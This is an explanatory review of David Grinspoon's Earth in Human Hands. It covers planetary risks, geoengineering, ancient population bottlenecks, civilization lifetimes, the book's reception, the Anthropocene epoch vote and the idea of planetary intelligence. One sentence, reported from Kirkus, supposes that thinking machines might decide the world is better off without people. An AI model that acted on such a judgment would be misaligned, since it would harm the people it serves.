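| This century | People | Stabilize population; build energy and farming systems that don't wreck natural ones |
| The next several hundred to a thousand years | Asteroids and comets | Find dangerous objects and deflect them |
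| Tens of thousands of years | Natural climate swings | Prevent ice ages and episodes of dangerous warming |
| Billions of years | The brightening Sun | Shade Earth, move it outward or leave |

Only the first row deals with damage that people do. In the others, people take charge of things that have always happened by chance.

The first row has the closest deadline. Grinspoon has no doubt that people will give up fossil fuels, but he thinks the speed of the change may determine whether climate disruption causes as much suffering in this century as wars, revolutions and famines did in the last. Population is moving the way he wants. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still at a record high in 2025.

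Asteroid defence has advanced a good deal since the book came out. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. This change was fully intentional, because people altered a natural body's course on purpose and measured the result. But deflection works only with enough warning, and Grinspoon points out that a dark comet from the edge of the solar system could arrive with very little.

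Grinspoon said in the lecture that people might need to interrupt the cycle of ice ages in 10,000 to 50,000 years. Stephen Barker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, without human emissions, the next ice age would begin within about 11,000 years. But Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues calculated in 2016 that releasing a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon would delay it for at least 100,000 years, and people have released roughly 700 billion so far. Inadvertent change has probably already solved much of the problem that Grinspoon leaves to deliberate engineering in the far future, but it has also caused the warming he wants to stop.

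### Apprentice planetary engineers

Grinspoon writes that people have "no choice at this point but to engineer Earth", but he calls quick fixes for the climate "exceedingly risky". The two statements are compatible because he uses "engineer" broadly. He told Space.com that planting forests, repairing the ozone layer and agreeing to cut emissions are all kinds of geoengineering. For now, he opposes "brute force", such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to dim the Sun.

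Grinspoon's caution about dimming the Sun is well founded. Spraying sulphate particles would probably cool the planet quickly, as the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did in 1991 when it lowered the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. But carbon dioxide would keep building up, so if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive within years. Sulphate particles also help chlorine destroy ozone, so they could set back the recovery of the ozone layer, his best example of planetary repair.

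Grinspoon's rule that an apprentice should start with the safe steps leaves open which steps are safe. Kirkus Reviews (2016) quotes a checklist from the book that puts "planting lots of trees" alongside ocean fertilization and genetic engineering. Fertilizing the sea to grow more algae is much riskier than planting trees, because the algae can use up nutrients and oxygen that other sea life needs. Even trees can add to warming in snowy regions, where a dark forest absorbs sunlight that open snow would reflect. According to The Space Review, Grinspoon endorses no particular technology in the book, so he leaves much of the hard judgment to others.

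Waiting for more knowledge is also risky if warming gets worse in the meantime. A government facing a disaster might try to dim sunlight even if no one had researched it. Grinspoon's advice to study the system first is a good argument for starting that research early, though it doesn't settle how far outdoor experiments should go.

Grinspoon acknowledges the ethical problems. If people can prevent extinctions, he asks, what is the right rate of extinction? Reducing it to zero would halt a process that has gone on for billions of years, while anything above zero means letting some species die out. He has no objection to wiping out smallpox, but asks about mosquitoes, which some birds eat. Preventing ice ages would also stop some new species from evolving. Grinspoon says he doesn't have an answer and doubts that anyone has thought the matter through.

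### Have people come through this before?

Grinspoon looks to the distant past for evidence that humans can cope. In the book excerpt published by the Washington Post, he describes ancestors who were nearly wiped out by climate change but survived by inventing new tools and new ways of living together. He writes in Scientific American that most humans seem to have died around 75,000 years ago, probably in a "volcanic winter", and that an earlier ice age had almost eradicated the predecessors of modern humans. He told Holland that only a few hundred people were left 190,000 years ago.

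The human population crash of 75,000 years ago now looks doubtful. In the 1990s, researchers including Stanley Ambrose linked a bottleneck (a sharp fall in population that leaves a mark in later people's genes) to the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have since found signs that people lived through it. In southern India, Michael Petraglia and colleagues found similar stone tools above and below the ash. Eugene Smith and colleagues reported in 2018 that people at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, had thrived through the eruption. Mud from Lake Malawi shows no sign that East Africa cooled much.

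Genomes show a severe bottleneck in the ancestors of people outside Africa. The usual explanation is that small groups left the continent and founded the populations elsewhere. Heng Li and Richard Durbin, who reconstructed population histories from individual genomes in 2011, found a much milder decline among Africans. A disaster that killed most humans everywhere should have left a clearer mark on the genomes of both groups.

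The evidence for the earlier crash is also weak. Grinspoon's version resembles an argument by the archaeologist Curtis Marean, who proposed that a harsh ice age beginning about 195,000 years ago reduced humans to a small population, some of whom survived on shellfish along the South African coast. Li and Durbin's reconstruction shows no collapse to a few hundred people at that time. If anything, the population appears larger then, though separation into several groups can produce the same pattern.

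In 2023, Haipeng Li, Yi-Hsuan Pan and colleagues proposed a far older population crash, which left about 1,280 breeding individuals some 900,000 years ago. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song have since argued that this crash is probably a statistical artefact.

Some of the archaeology does support Grinspoon. In 2024 John Kappelman and colleagues described a site in Ethiopia where people ate more fish as the climate dried around the time of the Toba eruption, apparently catching them in shrinking pools. The site shows the flexibility he admires, but not a near-extinction. But small groups that change their diet are solving a local problem, which he says humans have always been good at. Neanderthals also made tools and worked together, and they died out. The past is fair evidence that some people would survive a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that billions of strangers would prevent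 one.

### How long do civilizations last?

No technological civilization in human history has lasted for millions of years, so Grinspoon considers whether any might exist elsewhere. If a technological civilization appears in the galaxy every century, the short form of Drake's equation gives 10 existing at once for an average lifetime of 1,000 years, and a million for an average of 100 million years.

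Grinspoon expects civilizations to split into two groups, so an average lifespan can mislead. Most might fail soon after they gain the power to change their planets, while a few learn to manage that power and last almost indefinitely. If one civilization appears per century, and 99 in every 100 last 1,000 years while the other lasts 100 million, the galaxy holds about 10 young civilizations and 10,000 old ones. Nearly any civilization we could hear from would have survived the stage humans are in now. Detecting even one would be good news, because it would show that survival is possible. We would learn little from hearing nothing, because nobody knows how often civilizations appear.

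Grinspoon told Space.com that a good definition of intelligence is the ability to avoid wiping oneself out, and that humans don't meet it yet. The definition captures what he cares about, but it makes "intelligent civilizations last" true by definition and leaves open whether civilizations that are clever in the ordinary sense last.

Grinspoon suggests that astronomers could look for lasting civilizations by watching for planets that seem to have been altered on purpose, since such a civilization would probably protect its planet from impacts and climate swings. He admits that he doesn't know what such a planet would look like. If he is right that lasting civilizations are inconspicuous, those that manage their planets best might be the hardest to find.

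Machines may help whoever looks after a planet for that long. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book considers letting machines do our thinking for us, in the hope that they obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and don't decide the world is better off without people. Grinspoon's more modest alternative is for "much faster and more connected machines" to work with people who are also much more widely connected.

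## How did reviewers, scientists and the Anthropocene debate receive the book?

Reviewers mostly liked *Earth in Human Hands*. They found Grinspoon a likeable narrator and trusted his science, and they disagreed mainly about whether he put too much of himself into the book. The more serious objections come from geologists and social theorists who were debating the Anthropocene in general, not this book.

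### The reviews

Siegel, reviewing the book for Big Think, thinks Grinspoon is at his best when he digs into the science but needed a tougher editor. He estimates that without its "who's who in astrobiology", the book could have been about 150 pages shorter and probably twice as exciting. He also worries that readers will conclude from the Sagan stories that a scientific career starts with the right family friends. That worry is reasonable, because the family connection did give Grinspoon an advantage, but Siegel wrongly places both Grinspoon and his parents at Cornell. Grinspoon's father taught at Harvard, and Grinspoon himself went to Brown.

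Eicher enjoyed the memoir that Siegel would have cut, and wrote that one could hardly ask for more from a science book. Kirkus Reviews welcomed the book's optimism but called its approach "scattershot" and said it often feels like "an overblown Wired article". Carl Hays, in Booklist, made a similar point more favorably, calling the book less an orderly guidebook than a series of thoughtful discussions. Hays also writes that Grinspoon believes human self-awareness and creativity will win out, though Grinspoon says only that there is a chance.

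The Space Review called the book excellent but considered the chapter on sending messages to other stars a tangent. The chapter is more relevant to the book's theme than this criticism suggests, because the question of who may speak for Earth is a version of the Anthropocene dilemma.

Two reviewers noticed how old the central idea is. The reviewer for Ny Tid points out that people have talked about planetary stewardship and "spaceship Earth" since the 1960s, and suggests that the idea's growing popularity may be what is new. The same reviewer sees the book's strength in its long time scale, which makes the present look like an early and immature phase of the Anthropocene. Kirkus found Grinspoon's call to become a better planetary force less stirring than an older line, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it". Stewart Brand wrote that line in 1968 for his *Whole Earth Catalog*, and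 in 2017 he wrote the summary of Grinspoon's lecture for Long Now Talks.

Emma Marris reviewed the book for *Nature*. Grinspoon (2016), in *Nature Magazine reviews EARTH IN HUMAN HANDS*, quotes passages on his website that praise the clear, funny writing and the "joyous and optimistic" vision of taking responsibility for Earth. Marris was a likely ally, having argued in her own book *Rambunctious Garden* that people should manage nature openly instead of dreaming of wilderness. Grinspoon (2016), in *Excellent review of EARTH IN HUMAN HANDS by WBUR Boston*, also quotes the Boston radio station's praise of his knack for connecting discoveries with culture. Authors seldom post criticism of their books, so these extracts are weak evidence of what either reviewer thought overall.

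The book came out four weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and some reviewers connected the two. WBUR's reviewer called it timely for both the political environment and the planet's. The review in The Space Review opens with California's governor, Jerry Brown, promising a hall of scientists that if Trump turned off the climate satellites, the state would "launch its own damn satellite".

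The book received its first honour before publication, when Lee Billings, an editor at Scientific American, chose it for *The Best Science Books Of 2016* (2016), a list from the American radio show Science Friday. He grouped it with David Biello's *The Unnatural World* and Oliver Morton's *The Planet Remade* as essential reading on the Anthropocene. Biello reports from places where the planet is changing, and Morton covers geoengineering. Billings valued Grinspoon's book for its cosmic view, including the question of whether something like the Anthropocene could last hundreds of millions of years.

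According to Grinspoon's website, the book was also a finalist for the AAAS/Subaru prize for science books. Smithsonian magazine made it the Earth Optimism book of the month in August 2022. In 2025 the Library of Congress included it among 25 books that its Kluge Center had supported, but said the series does not endorse the authors' views. BookBrowse also carries praise from the novelist David Brin and from Jonathan Foley, then director of the California Academy of Sciences, but these are promotional blurbs rather than reviews.

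### Does Grinspoon think Earth is sentient?

Publishers Weekly called the book optimistic and informative, but its reviewer thought Grinspoon "overplays the Gaia metaphor of Earth being an integrated and sentient being". The idea that Earth is integrated is fairly ordinary science, since life, air, oceans and rocks affect one another, but a sentient Earth would itself be able to feel or perceive.

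The Washington Post excerpt doesn't support the idea that Earth was sentient before people arrived, though Publishers Weekly has a point about Grinspoon's language. He writes of "a planet with brains" and imagines a future in which the biosphere "finally woke up", but the brains he means are human ones. He also hedges the comparison with a living thing: "To the extent that we are like some kind of global organism", people are a clumsy one. The Ny Tid reviewer understood him to mean that satellites, computer models and human minds together work as a kind of nervous system for the planet. On that reading, Earth becomes aware only through people and their instruments.

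### Epoch, event or eon?

Grinspoon had said that the start of the Anthropocene mattered less than its end, but geologists kept arguing about the start for years. The Anthropocene Working Group eventually proposed an epoch beginning in the early 1950s, with a layer of mud in Crawford Lake, Ontario, as the reference point. In March 2024 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which is responsible for the most recent 2.6 million years of the geological time scale, rejected the proposal. Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024) reports 12 votes against, 4 in favour and 2 abstentions, when approval needed 60%.

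Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that a heated argument followed over whether the subcommission had kept to the rules. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024) upheld the result on 20 March, but added that "Anthropocene" would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

The geologists voted on an epoch rather than an eon, so the result does not refute Grinspoon, but two of the objections to the epoch are still a problem for him. As Sidik (2025) explains, critics said that the proposed epoch was only 72 years old, whereas epochs typically last millions of years. They also said that the future is not part of geological time, so geologists shouldn't name a unit because they expect people to go on leaving their mark. Both objections apply with much more force to Grinspoon's Sapiezoic eon, which for now is a hope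 described in geological terms. If the Phanerozoic so far had lasted one year, 72 years would be its last four seconds.

Many opponents of the epoch would rather call the Anthropocene an event. Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues made this case in 2024 in *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*. They define an event as a transformation of the planet, such as the rise of oxygen, that needs no sharp beginning. They compare asking when the Anthropocene started to asking when the English language did. They see the surge in human impact since 1950 as the steepest part of an older process. Giant dams, for instance, grew out of a long tradition of dam building, and by the early 1900s people had already dammed most waterways in populated areas. Supporters of the epoch object that tracing the process back some 50,000 years makes the recent changes look less important. Edgeworth and colleagues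 reply that they fully accept the recent surge and dispute only that it began at one moment.

This proposal fits Grinspoon's view better than the epoch does, because it also draws a comparison with the rise of oxygen and puts little weight on a starting date. Edgeworth and colleagues add that nobody can yet tell whether the event will prove to be on the scale of an epoch, a longer period or something else. That allows for an eon but gives no reason to expect one. The history of oxygen suggests caution, since geologists placed the start of the Proterozoic a little too early even though they knew everything that came after it.

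Scientists soon argued for an epoch again. In *Would Adding the Anthropocene to the Geologic Time Scale Matter?*, McCarthy, Head and colleagues (2025) argue that its length doesn't matter because Earth already works differently. Sidik reports that their evidence includes people using six times as much energy since the mid-20th century as in the previous 11,700 years. The ratio looks too high. Jaia Syvitski and colleagues calculated in 2020 that people had used about 22 zettajoules ($22 \times 10^{21}$ joules) since 1950, against 14.6 in the rest of the Holocene. That is about one and a half times as much, which is still remarkable for 70 years.

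Researchers at Stockholm University (2025) argue that if geologists applied the same logic to every epoch of the past 66 million years, they would have to either accept the Anthropocene or remove several epochs they now recognize. The Holocene is the obvious weak case because it is so short. Another commentary, summarized in AGU's *Commentaries and the importance of the Anthropocene* (2025), argues that an official epoch would unite people behind a common goal and counter nationalism. Grinspoon would welcome the unity, but the political benefits of naming an epoch are not geological evidence for it.

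McCarthy and colleagues define the new epoch by how the planet works, as Grinspoon does with his eon. But they rely on changes that have already happened, some of them irreversible. If civilization collapsed in the next century, their epoch could therefore still stand, but his eon would never have begun.

### The quarrel over a "good" Anthropocene

Many people defend the idea of the Anthropocene without needing it to be a formal epoch. *The meaning of the Anthropocene* (2024), a comment in *Nature*, describes a major planetary transition in the mid-20th century as a useful idea across the sciences and humanities, whatever geologists decide. Its many authors include the Australian philosopher Clive Hamilton, who accepts the Anthropocene but strongly objects to calling it good.

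Hamilton (2016) wrote *The Theodicy of the "Good Anthropocene"* before Grinspoon's book came out. He criticizes the ecologist Erle Ellis, who later co-wrote the paper on the Anthropocene as an event, and *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which predicts that technology will let people prosper while doing less harm to nature. A theodicy explains why a good God allows evil. Hamilton thinks the ecomodernists defend progress in a similar way, by treating the damage it does as a stage on the way to a happy ending. He says they deny that planetary boundaries limit growth, and expect people to thrive in a warmer world because they think history proves how flexible humans are.

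Some of this applies to Grinspoon, who also takes hope from a history of human flexibility. Survivors write such histories, however, and leave out the groups that failed to adapt. His picture of a biosphere waking up also makes the damage part of a hopeful story, which is what Hamilton dislikes. But Grinspoon disagrees with the ecomodernists, as Hamilton describes them, about growth. He insists that people live "on a finite world", and he rejects the assumption that successful civilizations keep expanding. He also thinks human survival may be at risk.

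A more awkward challenge comes from the Breakthrough Institute, an ecomodernist think tank in California, whose essay *Moving On from the Anthropocene* shares much of Grinspoon's reasoning. The essay compares human intelligence to photosynthesis as a new force in evolution, and argues that people cannot retreat from their influence and should use it deliberately.

The essay then points out that no single climate or ocean chemistry suits every species, so looking after the planet can only mean looking after people and the species they care about. Grinspoon wants technology to improve the survival prospects of all life, but a Terra Sapiens would have to choose which species to favour, and that goal gives it no basis for choosing. His unanswered question about the right rate of extinction suggests he has noticed the problem.

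Other critics object to the word "Anthropocene". Scientific American's *The Term "Anthropocene" Is Popular—and Problematic* reports the sociologist Eileen Crist's view that putting humans at the centre of everything caused the crisis. On this view, a plan for enlightened people to steer the planet repeats the mistake.

The article also reports the complaint that the name blames everyone for what relatively few people did. It contrasts the last survivor of an uncontacted tribe in the Brazilian Amazon, whose carbon emissions were practically zero, with Rex Tillerson, a former head of ExxonMobil. According to the economist Lucas Chancel, the top tenth of emitters produced 48% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the bottom half 12%. Some scholars prefer the name "Capitalocene". Andreas Malm traces the epoch to the coal-fired factories of 19th-century England, and Jason Moore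 to European expansion from the 15th century.

Grinspoon answers the charge of arrogance by arguing that modesty can be a way of dodging responsibility. Salit reports in Brown Alumni Magazine that Grinspoon directly addresses the words "arrogant" and "narcissistic" in the book, and quotes his reply, "We have to come to grips with our own significance." On his website, Grinspoon (2016) reverses Sagan's phrase "great demotions", which referred to the discoveries that removed humans from the centre of the cosmos. He calls the Anthropocene a "great promotion", to a job that people never applied for and may not be able to do. This is a good but incomplete reply to Crist, because people affect the whole planet whether or not they think highly of themselves, but that doesn't show they would manage it well.

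Grinspoon has less to say about unequal responsibility. In the Washington Post excerpt he describes people as "not evil, just confused", which is a poor description of some of those involved. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had accurately projected global warming from the late 1970s onward, while the company publicly cast doubt on it. Kirkus objects to Grinspoon's line "We didn't ask for this" because people did ask for it by demanding cheap goods and petrol, but this objection also treats people as a single group.

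Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) come closer to an answer in a footnote to *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*. They reject any "triumphalist narrative" with Western capitalist societies at the top, and suggest that a future global civilization may need the wisdom of cultures that globalization trampled. The footnote addresses the charge of celebrating the powerful, but not the question of who should pay for the repairs.

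### From the book to "planetary intelligence"

Scientists who look for other civilizations were an obvious audience for the book, and the report from NASA's 2018 workshop on technosignatures in Houston cites *Earth in Human Hands*. Technosignatures are signs of technology that astronomers could detect from a distance. The citation shows that the book had entered the field's literature, but it doesn't mean that NASA agrees with Grinspoon about the Anthropocene.

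The 2022 paper develops the book's ideas much further. It also cites the book, but since Grinspoon is one of the three authors, this is no sign of independent support. The authors define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on a planetary scale and has become part of how the planet's systems work. They describe four possible stages:

| Stage | Example | Effect on the planet | What the air might show |
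|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth in the Archean | Too few feedbacks for life to shape the planet strongly | Mostly carbon dioxide, near chemical equilibrium |
| Mature biosphere | Earth after the Proterozoic | Life and planet shape each other, which may keep conditions steady | Plentiful oxygen, far from equilibrium |
| Immature technosphere | Earth today | Technology pushes the planet into new states without regard to civilization's own health | New pollutants such as CFCs; altered carbon dioxide and methane |
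| Mature technosphere | None known | A civilization adjusts the feedbacks to keep itself and the biosphere stable | Gases at deliberately chosen levels |

Frank and colleagues rank today's Earth below a planet with a mature biosphere and no technology, because such a biosphere sustains itself. They count the response to ozone loss only as a "nascent" case of planetary intelligence, because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally. It is hard to picture what would count as a full case, but they suggest that knowledge of human impacts would have to feed back into behaviour around the world, perhaps with the help of artificial intelligence.

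They also admit that what is good for a group may differ from what its members prefer. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Critics ask whose preferences count when people speak of "humanity", and the same question would therefore apply to a mature technosphere.

The most speculative part of the paper is about life before people. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses information that matters to its survival. The paper considers whether the biosphere might do something similar when it responds to a change in oxygen, in which case the planet's microbes could be said to know things collectively. This is closer to what Publishers Weekly complained about than anything in the Washington Post excerpt. But the paper also quotes Margulis, who described Gaia as "less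 a single live entity than a huge set of interacting ecosystems".

The step from feedback to knowledge is doubtful. The daisies of Daisyworld regulate their planet without knowing anything about it, so Frank and his co-authors would need to show what "knowledge" explains that "feedback" doesn't. They are modest about the work, which they call a "thought experiment", according to the University of Rochester, where Frank teaches.

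Globaïa has since used the paper's account of planetary intelligence as a foundation for what it calls Planetary Sapience, a condition that people would reach through coordinated changes in technology, institutions and culture. The proposal turns the thought experiment into a programme for action without testing it.

In 2025, Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues worked out ten scenarios for Earth's technology a thousand years from now and asked what an astronomer elsewhere would see. In three of them, the atmosphere looked the same as it did before farming, even though technology was widespread. That fits Grinspoon's suspicion that lasting civilizations are hard to notice, though imagined futures can show only that such a civilization is conceivable. The result also complicates the last row of the table, because a civilization that looked after its planet well might leave its atmosphere unchanged.
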